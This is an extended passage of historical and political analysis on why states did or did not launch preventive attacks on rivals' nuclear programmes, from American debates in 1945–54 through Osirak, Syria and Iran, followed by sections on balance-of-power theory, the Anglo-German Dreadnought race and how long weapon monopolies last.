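Paul Avey's *Tempting Fate* (2019) asks why states without nuclear weapons ever confront states that have them. He argues that they take care to keep the conflict below the level at which their opponent would gain more than it lost by using nuclear weapons. A country with a strong army has to be more careful than one with a weak army, which its opponent can defeat without nuclear weapons. This fits Soviet caution in Berlin, where a war would have threatened all of Western Europe and given the United States its best reason to use the bomb.

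### The Americans who wanted to strike first

Some Americans considered using force to prevent a Soviet bomb almost as soon as they had their own. In early 1946 General Groves of the Manhattan Project wrote that a truly realistic United States would destroy any potential enemy's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The historian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war was widespread in the armed forces after 1945, but that leaders often spoke about it cryptically because it violated the American ideal of never striking first.

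In September 1945 the American air force estimated that it would need 123 to 466 atomic bombs ready on the first day of a war to cripple an enemy immediately. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog reads the estimate as a plan for an American first strike, but it could equally describe a plan to respond at once to a Soviet attack, since the text refers to "initiation of hostilities" without specifying which side would start the war.

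The philosopher Bertrand Russell, the most famous civilian in this debate, wanted the Western powers between 1945 and 1948 to use the monopoly to force the Soviet Union into a world government that would control atomic weapons. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, concludes that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* argues instead that he proposed a conditional threat, which he hoped would make war unnecessary.

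The choice between the two readings matters more for Russell's reputation than for the policy. An ultimatum works only if the other side believes it, and if the other side still refuses, the government that issued it must either fight or back down. Stalin's conduct in London suggests he would have refused. Winston Churchill, then Britain's leader of the opposition, also wanted to confront the Soviet Union with terms while only the United States had the bomb.

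Talk of preventive war became louder after the monopoly ended. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested that the United States consider starting a war to bring about peace. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic facilities within a week if ordered to. Time's *Background For War* reported that the air force suspended Anderson and that Truman stopped official discussion of the subject. In a broadcast on 1 September, Truman called preventive war "the weapon of dictators".

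### NSC 68 and the wasting asset

The government had already considered the idea in private. After the Soviet test, Truman ordered a review of American strategy, and a group led by Paul Nitze of the State Department completed it in April 1950. The resulting paper, the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by the middle of 1954, enough to seriously damage the United States if about half reached their targets.

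In NSC 68, Nitze's group took the case for preventive war seriously but rejected it on practical and moral grounds. An American attack would be powerful, but it would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, and the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. The war would be long and might ruin the countries the United States was trying to protect. Many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and victory would do little to settle the ideological conflict. The paper instead recommended a rapid build-up of American forces. It still allowed for preemption if the United States knew that a Soviet attack was coming, in which case it should strike first if possible.

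The historian Marc Trachtenberg's article "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988–89), whose title quotes a phrase from the period, argues that many American officials between 1949 and 1954 understood that their nuclear advantage was temporary, and that the question of what to do before it disappeared strongly affected their policy. In his account, they were reluctant to risk a wider war in Korea while American forces were weak, and became more willing once the build-up had given them the advantage. A review roundtable from the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF credits him with showing that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than many scholars had thought.

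Trachtenberg's account explains why the debate peaked when it did. In 1946 the United States had few bombs and expected to keep its monopoly for years. By 1950 it had hundreds and knew that the Soviet Union was building its own. In mid-1952 it had 841, while *NSC 68* had projected that the Soviet Union would have no more than 90. The best time for a preventive war may therefore have come after the monopoly ended, when the United States was much better able to fight one and the Soviet Union could still do little damage to American cities.

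Officials under Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, continued to raise the possibility of preventive war. In the radio commentary *Preempt or Prevent*, Gilbert recalls that a committee chaired that year by the retired general James Doolittle proposed giving the Soviet Union two years to come to terms, in effect an ultimatum. Eisenhower wrote privately in September that an endless arms race might force the country to ask whether it had a duty to start a war at the best moment. But in 1954 he publicly rejected preventive war. Rauch, in *Learning From Ike*, doubts that a politician of Rauch's own time could have rejected it so firmly without being ridiculed. That summer Eisenhower also asked a group of officers what the United States would do with a victory that left everything between the Elbe and Vladivostok in ruins. By the end of the year his government had made the rejection formal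 policy.

### Why the United States did not attack

A shortage of bombs is a good explanation for American restraint in the first three years. It would not explain restraint by a state with a stronger monopoly, and it cannot explain American restraint in the early 1950s, when bombs were plentiful. Truman did not seriously consider using them even in Korea, where the enemy had none. Holloway mentions three reasons: the lack of good targets, the danger of a wider war and strong opposition from allied governments.

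The Soviet army was a more lasting obstacle to an American attack. It was in effect a substitute for a nuclear deterrent, because as long as it could occupy Western Europe, an attack would have led to America's allies losing their freedom. More bombs of the same kind would have reduced this danger slowly, by cutting off the army's fuel. A weapon that could stop an army within days, or destroy the government that commanded it, would have removed the danger altogether.

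*Historical Trends on Preemption* ranks moral aversion to starting a war first among several reasons why the United States did not exploit its monopoly. George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) also gives weight to Americans' moral and political reluctance, alongside the practical obstacles. A larger arsenal would not have removed this reluctance, and might have increased it by raising the death toll of an attack. But because part of the objection was to the killing itself, a weapon that could disarm the Soviet Union with few deaths would have been easier to justify, even to people who disliked starting wars.

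It is hard to tell how much morality restrained the United States, because the practical arguments usually weighed against an attack too. When Truman condemned preventive war, his planners were telling him that one would not bring a quick victory and would lose Europe. By the time the United States could have done much more damage to the Soviet Union, the Soviet Union could damage it too. An attack never looked certain to succeed with few losses, so moral objections were never the only reason to hold back. A different government with the same bombs might also have decided differently, and Stalin could not know how long American restraint would last.

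The CIA expected the Soviet bomb later than it came, which also gave American leaders little reason to hurry. Better intelligence, unlike a larger arsenal, would have corrected the mistake. It might also have brought the debate of 1950 forward to 1947 or 1948, when the United States had even fewer bombs to fight with.

Finally, many officials did not think they needed a war. George Kennan, the diplomat who did most to shape early American policy towards the Soviet Union, believed that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler and that patient resistance could contain him. A stronger monopoly would have made Kennan's advice easier to follow, because a government that feels safe behind its lead is more willing to wait.

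## Attacks on other states' nuclear programmes

The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme, but governments have often considered attacking a rival's nuclear facilities, and several have done so. Their decisions are the closest thing to a test of when a state will use force to stop a rival from getting a decisive weapon.

### The record since 1941

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) analyses the known cases up to 2000. Fuhrmann and Kreps define an attack as force that a state authorises against facilities related to a nuclear weapons programme, intended to delay the bomb. They also looked for cases in which a government seriously considered an attack but decided against it. Their list of such cases is probably incomplete, because historians can only find these plans where governments have opened their archives or officials have talked.

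The earliest attack was a failed British commando raid in 1942 on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway. German scientists needed heavy water for their reactors, and Allied bombers and saboteurs attacked the plant several more times. During their war in the 1980s, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors, and American aircraft bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in the Gulf War of 1991. Fuhrmann and Kreps later extended the record to 2007 and counted 16 attacks in all. According to *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012), only two took place in peacetime: Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007. Fuhrmann and Kreps apparently treat American strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 as part of a continuing conflict.

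Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes many attacks that states considered but never carried out. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's main nuclear site during the crisis of 1967. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help to attack a South African plant but did not get it. Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. Pakistani officials considered attacking Indian installations in 1984. India and Pakistan could each hit the other's reactors, and in 1988 they agreed not to.

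In Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical analysis, a history of violent conflict between two states makes an attack, or serious consideration of one, more likely. The estimated coefficient is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.9 to 4.8. Other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate, so a calculation error is unlikely. The rerun didn't test whether Fuhrmann and Kreps classified the cases correctly.

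Governments are also more likely to consider attacking authoritarian countries than democracies. Every non-nuclear state on Fuhrmann's list of attacks was undemocratic. He suggests that other governments expect a dictator with nuclear weapons to behave more recklessly. Alliances may explain part of the difference. Britain and France built their bombs as allies of the United States, so a Soviet raid on either could have started a world war.

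Leaders who discuss an attack usually ask whether it would succeed, whether the target could retaliate and whether other countries would condemn it. But Fuhrmann notes that many such factors were not statistically significant in the 2010 analysis. With so few attacks to study, only a large effect would be detectable.

### China in 1963 and 1969

In the early 1960s the United States had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads and China had none, but President Kennedy feared a Chinese test more than almost any other event he could foresee. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to show that his officials drew up contingency plans for air strikes and considered a raid by commandos from Taiwan. One official recalled Kennedy wondering aloud about sending an anonymous aircraft to destroy China's facilities, since China had "only got a couple".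 The National Security Archive (2001), a research institute in Washington, adds that Kennedy's aides and the CIA discussed preventive action with senior Taiwanese officials. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later dismissed all this as talk.

American intelligence on China's nuclear programme was poor. In 1960 analysts only occasionally had satellite photographs of China, and the most important sites were too far inland for spy planes to reach easily. Analysts assumed that China would use plutonium for its first bomb, as the other nuclear powers had done, and thought a test was most likely in 1963. China tested a uranium bomb on 16 October 1964. If the United States had bombed only the plants it associated with plutonium, the test might have gone ahead on schedule.

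In October 1963 Robert Johnson of the State Department completed a study of what a Chinese bomb would change. The National Security Archive quotes the study's judgement that the weapon would have "direct military value" in deterring an attack on China. But Johnson did not expect it to help China attack other countries, because the United States could still do far more damage to China than China could to the United States. In the terms of the bargaining models, he expected a small shift in power. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his conclusion that existing policies required "no change".

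The Diplomat's title overstates the study's influence. According to Burr and Richelson, Bundy was still attracted to using force after reading Johnson's arguments. The United States also lacked a partner, since Kennedy's approach to Khrushchev about the Chinese programme in 1961 and later American approaches to Moscow all failed. An attack without Soviet support would have been politically damaging, and by the summer of 1964 President Johnson was running for election and wanted to avoid a confrontation. After the test, his officials continued to discuss force, but only as a response to major Chinese aggression.

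Five years later the Soviet Union considered attacking the same programme. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March 1969. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities. The Americans, who had once sought Soviet help for such an attack, made clear that they opposed one.

By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb and probably had a few dozen nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union was far stronger and might have destroyed most of them, but it could not be sure of destroying them all. An attack would also have risked a long land war against a country of 800 million people. The Soviet Union never attacked, but Chinese leaders were alarmed enough to leave Beijing for a time that autumn, and they agreed to hold talks about the border. The threat may have achieved all that the Soviet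 government wanted, but it did not stop China from building more weapons.

### North Korea in 1994

In the early 1990s inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, found irregularities in North Korea's account of its nuclear work. American intelligence suspected that North Korea might already have separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs. The main facilities were at a single known site, Yongbyon. William Perry, the defence secretary, later said that the American government had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it".

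The difficulty was that Seoul, the South Korean capital, lies within range of North Korean artillery. In 1994 American commanders estimated that a war could kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in the first three months. North Korea was much weaker than the United States and may not have had a usable bomb, but it could do terrible damage to an American ally.

The two governments signed an agreement that October, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel and a promise of new reactors. The agreement collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Diplomacy had delayed its plutonium programme by about eight years without a war. An air strike might have delayed it for longer, but nobody can say how much damage the resulting war would have done.

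### Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

Iraq's Osirak reactor was an easier target. France had supplied it, its location was public, and Iraq had no comparable reactor. Iranian aircraft had already damaged it slightly in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran. When Israel destroyed it in June 1981, Iraq was too busy fighting Iran to retaliate. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

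Israel knew where the reactor was but knew much less about what Iraq meant to do with it. Osirak was officially a civilian facility and subject to IAEA inspection, but Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed Saddam Hussein would use it to build bombs and destroy Israel. This fits Fuhrmann and Kreps's argument that states with a history of war tend to assume the worst about each other. Iraqi troops had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973.

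In 2007 Israel found that Syria was secretly building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Israel asked the United States to bomb it. President George W. Bush thought the mission would be militarily simple, but declined because he expected an unannounced attack on a sovereign country to cause "severe blowback". Israel then destroyed the reactor before it began operating.

Few governments condemned Israel's raid on the Syrian reactor. Syria, which had never admitted that it was building one, bulldozed the site and did not retaliate. Israel also stayed silent, which made it easier for the Syrian president to pretend that nothing important had happened. A secret programme, if the attacker can find it, can therefore be safer to attack than a public one.

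### Iran since 2025

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news coverage implied. Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly, and Iran had spread its nuclear work over many sites. By 2025 the two countries had exchanged direct attacks, in April and October 2024, and Israeli aircraft had badly damaged Iran's air defences.

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. The United States joined in on 22 June, striking the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire ended the fighting after 12 days. The United States and Israel started a second war on 28 February 2026, in which nuclear facilities again came under attack, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports. Fuhrmann had warned years earlier that Iran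 might close the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route. By June 2026, talks to end the war centred on reopening it, according to JNS's *IAEA 'can't provide any information' on Tehran's enriched uranium*.

People still disagree about how much the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear programme achieved. President Trump said they had "obliterated" the programme. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later claimed one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could resume some enrichment within months.

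These estimates mostly concern Iran's ability to enrich more uranium, but it may still have the uranium it had already enriched. Its last verified stockpile included 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA's rule of thumb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb, so the stockpile would be enough for about ten. Grossi gives the same figure in Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade*. Enriching natural uranium to 60 per cent takes well over nine-tenths of the work needed to reach the 90 per cent typical of weapons.

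In mid-November 2026 the IAEA still could not say where this uranium was. Grossi had described a "widespread impression" that it remained near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. On 12 June 2025 Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit the next day. The bombing prevented the visit, and *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear* (Weiss, 2026) reports that nobody has confirmed the plant's exact location.

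The strikes on Iran destroyed equipment, but the attackers also lost much of their knowledge of what remained. Before the strikes, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. Since then Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites, arguing that it need not admit them while the United States threatens to attack. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the American government has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. The offer suggests that American intelligence has gaps.

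### Delay and determination

An attack can set a programme back and also make the target want the bomb more. Suppose a country needs *R* more years at its present pace, an attack destroys *D* years of work, and the country then works *k* times as fast. It will now need (*R* + *D*)/*k* years, so the attack delays the bomb only if

D > (k − 1) × R

A country that was ten years from a bomb and loses three years of work to an attack will get the bomb sooner than it otherwise would have if it then works more than 30 per cent faster. A country that was only two years away would have to work more than two and a half times as fast.

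Whether Israel's raid on Osirak worked depends on what Iraq would have done without it. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, uses Iraqi sources to argue that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, though it also forced Iraq to take a slower technical route. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, adds that the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium for weapons. If both are right, the programme that the raid triggered was more dangerous than the reactor it destroyed.

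Defenders of the raid can reply that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended its programme. Fuhrmann and Kreps also point out that France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the raid. Without the raid, Saddam might still have decided to build a bomb, and he would then have had a reactor and a foreign supplier. Braut-Hegghammer has strong evidence of what Iraq did after 1981, but archives cannot establish what it would have done otherwise.

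Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude from the wider record that the peacetime strikes caused modest delays. Wartime attacks did less, because bombs missed or planners did not know where the important facilities were, which is why American forces left some Iraqi sites untouched in 1991. The strikes that worked came long before the target could have built a bomb, when the legal case for attacking was weakest.

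Delay may be enough if something else then removes the danger. Syria fell into civil war four years after losing its reactor and is not known to have built another. Iran is a harder case, because its scientists already know how to enrich uranium. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that attacks on states with advanced capabilities may intensify their efforts and drive them underground. There is no public evidence that Iran has built a bomb since the attacks of June 2025, but the attackers went to war again within nine months, and Trump said the purpose was to prevent Iran from getting a bomb.

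### Who attacks whom

| Attacker and target | Target's nuclear weapons | Target's other means of retaliation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 1963–64 | None | War against American allies in Asia | No attack |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | A few dozen, vulnerable | Long land war | No attack |
| United States and North Korea, 1994 | Perhaps material for one or two | Artillery near Seoul | No attack |
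| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | None | Few, while at war with Iran | Attack |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | None | Missiles, which it did not use | Attack |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 | None | Missiles, allied militias, the Strait of Hormuz | Attack, then a second war |

In all six cases the state considering an attack was stronger than its target, and the target had no secure nuclear arsenal. Three of the six ended without an attack, so these conditions may make an attack possible but clearly do not make it likely. The harm the target could do through conventional retaliation better distinguishes the cases that ended in an attack from those that did not. Iran could do a good deal of harm, but less in 2025 than two years earlier.

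Weaker states have occasionally tried to attack stronger ones. Libya wanted to attack Israel's Dimona reactor in 1981 but could not find a partner. Iraq fired missiles at the reactor in 1991 and missed. Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons, but Iraq was already losing a war when it fired, so it had less to fear from retaliation than a state at peace.

Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical analysis covers attacks on states that did not yet have nuclear weapons, so this record cannot by itself prove that the weapons protect their owners. Sobek, Foster and Robison provide a better test by following states before and after they get the bomb. They find that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to having the bomb and falls sharply once it has one. Their data cover military conflict in general, so they do not show how often the nuclear programme was the reason for an attack.

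Most of these attackers already had nuclear weapons and wanted to stop another state from getting them. Israel, for example, is the only nuclear power in the Middle East, though it has never acknowledged its arsenal. The cases are therefore mainly evidence about whether a leading state will use force to keep its advantage. They contain very little evidence that states which have fallen behind will attack the leader, and the few such attempts achieved nothing.

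### Programmes that never began

A count of attacks can understate the influence of force. As Debs and Monteiro's model implies, a government that expects an attack may never start a programme. Suppose 20 countries want the bomb. Ten give up because they fear an attack. The other ten go ahead, and two of them are attacked. A historian who studies only the programmes that went ahead will find that 20 per cent were attacked. But force, or the fear of it, stopped or disrupted the plans of 12 of the original 20 countries.

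It is hard to identify states that gave up nuclear weapons programmes because they feared attack. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, the year the United States invaded Iraq. Libya agreed to give up its programme in December 2003. Fear of invasion may have influenced both governments, but Libya also wanted an end to sanctions and had been negotiating for years.

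Attackers also choose which programmes to strike, and Israel struck those of Iraq and Syria when each depended on one vulnerable reactor. The delays it achieved are therefore a poor guide to how much bombing would delay a programme with many sites. Iran had years to study both raids and built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain.

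## Catching up, forming alliances and working around a lead

States that have fallen behind a rival have seldom attacked it. More often they have looked for allies, built the new weapon themselves, or invested in something the leader's weapon could not stop.

### Alliances on land and at sea

In the usual version of balance-of-power theory, other great powers should ally against whichever state is strongest. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) tests this on the past five centuries. It measures how often other great powers allied against Europe's leading land power and, separately, against the world's leading sea power, and how many joined each alliance.

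They found that great powers in Europe frequently allied against a dominant land power. In an earlier study of the years 1495 to 1999, they had found that this tendency was strong only once the leader had about a third of the great powers' military capabilities. At sea, by contrast, great powers allied with the leading power more often than against it, and the more naval power a state had, the fewer and smaller the alliances against it were.

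*Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010), a blog post reprinting part of the article, gives their explanation. A large army can cross a border, occupy territory and depose a government. A navy can do much less of this, and states with large navies have mostly wanted trade. A country that fears its neighbour may even find the leading sea power a useful ally.

Five centuries of data include only a handful of leading sea powers, chiefly Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. If Britain and the United States were unusually easy to live with for other reasons, that could explain the result. There are also exceptions, such as the American War of Independence, when France, Spain and the Netherlands all fought Britain, and Britain lost the colonies.

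If Levy and Thompson are right, a technological lead will provoke an opposing alliance mainly when it helps the leader conquer territory. They treat air and space power as the modern successors of sea power, but long-range nuclear missiles do not fit that category well. Missiles cannot occupy a country, but a state that could destroy any capital without fear of retaliation would be much more frightening than a state with a large navy.

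### Why balancing fails

Most theories of balancing come from the history of modern Europe. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined eight cases from other times and places, covering more than 2,000 years, and concluded that international systems have no general tendency towards balance. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) presents the cases at greater length. They range from the Assyrian Empire to East Asia before 1900, and in most of them one state came to dominate its neighbours.

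Weaker states often fail to combine because each would prefer the others to bear the burden. Suppose four states face a rising power. Each values its independence at 100, gives up 20 if it joins an alliance, and adds 15 percentage points to the alliance's chance of success. If all four join, each gives up 20 and gains 60. But only 15 of that gain comes from a state's own membership, so each does better by staying out whatever the others do. A state on the rising power's border may join anyway, because its army is already in place and it gives up less by joining.

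The rising power can make this worse by offering some of its rivals a deal. In ancient China, the state of Qin cultivated distant states while it attacked nearby ones, and between 230 and 221 BCE it conquered its six remaining rivals one by one. States can also ally against the wrong threat. In 201 BCE, Rhodes and Pergamum asked Rome for help against Macedon. Rome defeated Macedon and later dominated the whole Greek world, including the states that had asked for its help.

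Kaufman and colleagues also discuss an older argument that Europe was different because new great powers kept joining the system from outside. Russia and later the United States helped defeat states that might otherwise have dominated the continent. No outside powers exist to join a system that spans the whole world, so balancing against a state that led the entire world may be less dependable than the European record suggests.

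However, none of the states that Assyria, Qin or Rome conquered had a nuclear arsenal. A small state that has one today might be able to deter a conqueror without allies, which makes the failure of an alliance less dangerous. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a summary of Daniel Nexon's review of four books on the subject, concludes that the stronger versions of the theory are inconsistent with the evidence. A weaker version might be consistent with it, in which states worry about relative power but their efforts may not produce a balance.

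### The United States after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States no longer had an equal. The political scientist Christopher Layne predicted in 1993 that new great powers would rise to balance it between 2000 and 2010. By the mid-2000s, the United States accounted for more than two-fifths of the world's military spending, but no alliance had formed against it.

In *World Out of Balance* (2008), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that the American lead was too large to balance. Several major states would have had to combine, and each would have been tempted to leave the expense and danger to the others. Geography made this harder because the United States is an ocean away from the other great powers, which are close to one another. Any country that armed itself heavily enough to challenge the United States would have frightened its neighbours first, and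 they could have turned to Washington for protection.

This resembles Levy and Thompson's explanation but has a different implication. If the lead itself prevents balancing, the United States could behave much more aggressively and still face no alliance, but if other states held back because it was not trying to conquer them, an alliance would become likely once it tried. We cannot tell from the years after 1991 which is right, because the United States was both very strong and uninterested in annexing other great powers' territory.

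Some scholars replied that states had balanced in a milder way. Robert Pape and T. V. Paul described "soft balancing", such as the diplomatic resistance of France, Germany and Russia to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Critics quoted by Kaufman and colleagues saw only ordinary diplomatic disagreement. The critics have the better argument, because the invasion went ahead and, if every disagreement counts as balancing, no evidence could disprove the theory.

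China's rise is a stronger objection. Brooks and Wohlforth (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, argue that the United States is still well ahead of China and that the world does not have two or more comparable great powers. Shifrinson (2023), in *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, agrees that the United States is the most powerful country but thinks the indicators Brooks and Wohlforth use show that its period without equals is over. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* counts three great powers today, with Russia as the third. Much of this dispute is about how close a rival must be to count as an equal.

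Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, argues that pursuing primacy provokes other states to balance. China and Russia have grown closer, and announced a partnership with "no limits" in February 2022, but they have not promised to fight for each other. China has mostly relied on its own growth, which it would have wanted anyway, so its rise is only partly a response to American power. Its military build-up is better evidence of balancing, and that build-up took decades to make China a serious competitor.

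### The Dreadnought race

In December 1906 the British navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with ten 12-inch guns and steam turbines. Earlier battleships usually had four guns of that size and were about three knots slower. Dreadnought could outrun and outgun any of them, and navies soon measured their strength by how many ships of this type they had.

Critics complained that by building Dreadnought, Britain had thrown away its lead. It had far more of the older battleships than Germany, and now both countries had to start again. Crisher and Souva's *Power at Sea* measures naval power by the total tonnage of a country's active warships. That is useful over long periods but would barely show this change, because the old ships weighed as much as before. But Britain could not have prevented such ships from being built. The American Congress had authorised two battleships with only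 heavy guns in March 1905, before Britain began building Dreadnought.

Germany laid down its first comparable ship, Nassau, in July 1907 and commissioned it in October 1909. It also had to enlarge its docks and widen the Kiel Canal so that the new ships could pass between the Baltic and the North Sea. The following counts include battlecruisers, which carried similar guns but were faster and had thinner armour.

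| Date | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1907 | 1 | 0 |
| End of 1909 | 7 | 2 |
| End of 1911 | 14 | 9 |
| End of 1913 | 27 | 17 |
| Outbreak of war, August 1914 | 29 | 18 |

Counts differ by a ship or two, depending on when a new ship is considered ready. In early 1909 British ministers warned that Germany might have 17 by the spring of 1912, and the leader of the opposition thought it might have 21 or more. Germany had nine by then. The British government had been divided over whether to order four or six new ships in 1909, but it ordered eight. Britain's mistaken fear of losing its lead made the lead larger, as America's did with the missile gap.

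Germany caught up quickly at first and then stopped gaining. In 1912 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the navy, announced that Britain would keep 60 per cent more of these ships than Germany. Britain had 61 per cent more when war broke out. It had a strong reason to pay for this lead because it depended on imported food. Germany also had to pay for an army that could fight France and Russia, and in 1913 its government chose to expand that army by more than 100,000 men.

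*Sea Power* (Koyama, Rahman and Sng, 2017), a preliminary paper, uses a model of two rival navies to argue that the rivals' spending converges as ships become more powerful and more expensive, and that this convergence can lead to war. The Anglo-German figures fit the predicted convergence up to 1911, but after that Britain's willingness to outspend Germany mattered more than the change in technology.

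### German fear of a British attack

Germany's naval programme was vulnerable to a preventive attack for many years. Alfred von Tirpitz, who directed it, expected the fleet to pass through a "danger zone" when it would be large enough to alarm Britain but too small to defend itself. Germans had in mind the precedent of 1807, when Britain bombarded Copenhagen and seized neutral Denmark's fleet to stop Napoleon from using it.

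The fear had some basis. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the British navy, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain should "Copenhagen" the German fleet. The king told him he must be mad. In February 1905 Arthur Lee, a junior minister, said in a speech that the navy would strike before the other side could read in the newspapers that war had been declared. In January 1907 a rumour that Fisher was coming spread through Kiel, the main German naval base, and some parents reportedly kept their children home from school.

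Britain did not attack Germany. It could afford to build more ships, and it settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, so it could concentrate its fleet near home. This fits Levy's view that a state is less tempted by preventive war when it has other ways to protect itself. An attack would also have started a war with Europe's strongest land power, and Britain could not have ended that war with its navy alone.

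Fear of a British attack did not stop the German programme either, but it made Tirpitz cautious. At a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912, he asked for any war to wait another 18 months, until the widened canal was ready. The danger zone may have done harm by convincing German leaders that Britain was hostile and that they needed the fleet even more.

### How long a weapon monopoly lasts

Almost three years passed before a second navy had a ship like Dreadnought. Other weapons have spread much faster or much more slowly.

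| Technology | First state | Second state | Duration of monopoly | Record of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship, in service | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 2 years 10 months | Ships' commissioning dates |
| Atomic bomb, first test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month | Official lists of nuclear tests |
| Hydrogen bomb, first two-stage test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years | Official lists of nuclear tests |
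| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months | Public launch records |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads, in service | United States, June 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | about 5 years | American air force records and intelligence estimates |
| Stealth aircraft of the state's own design, in service | United States, October 1983 | China, 2017 | about 33 years | American air force records and Chinese state media |

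The length of the American hydrogen bomb monopoly depends heavily on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The first American device weighed about 80 tons, and no aircraft could have delivered it. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. If that bomb counts, the monopoly lasted only nine months. The four-month gap in satellites also needs context, because the United States could have launched one before the Soviet Union did if it had given the project a higher priority. It spent those four months finishing work that was already well advanced, so the gap is weak evidence of how fast a country can copy a technology from scratch.

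The American monopoly on stealth aircraft lasted the longest, but it did not make the United States impossible to resist. In March 1999 a Serbian unit shot down an F-117 stealth aircraft with a Soviet-designed missile system from the early 1960s. Several American allies also bought F-35s and received them before or soon after China built its own stealth aircraft. A leader can also keep most of its advantage after its monopoly ends, as the United States did after the first Soviet atomic test.

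### Cost and organisation

Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains such differences by what a state needs to adopt an innovation. It needs money, especially if the technology has no civilian market to share the cost. It also needs organisational change, as armed forces may have to retrain their people, promote different specialists and give up habits that have served them well.

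The aircraft carrier required a great deal of money and organisational change. Britain commissioned the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by 1941 only Britain, the United States and Japan could use carriers effectively in a major war, and Britain had fallen behind the other two. Copying the ship was easier than training pilots, coordinating attacks by dozens of aircraft and letting aviators command officers who had spent their careers on battleships. Suicide bombing costs very little, but Horowitz finds that long-established armed groups, such as the Provisional IRA, were slow to adopt it because it did not fit the way they were organised.

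Horowitz's framework helps explain several entries in the table. Battleships were expensive, but Germany already had shipyards, a gun industry and trained crews, and could use the new ships much as it had used the old ones. The atomic bomb required an enormous industrial effort but less reorganisation of the armed forces, so a determined government could get one by spending enough. He also expects innovations that mainly require organisational change to help newer powers overtake older ones, because an established military has more habits to give up.

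### Complexity

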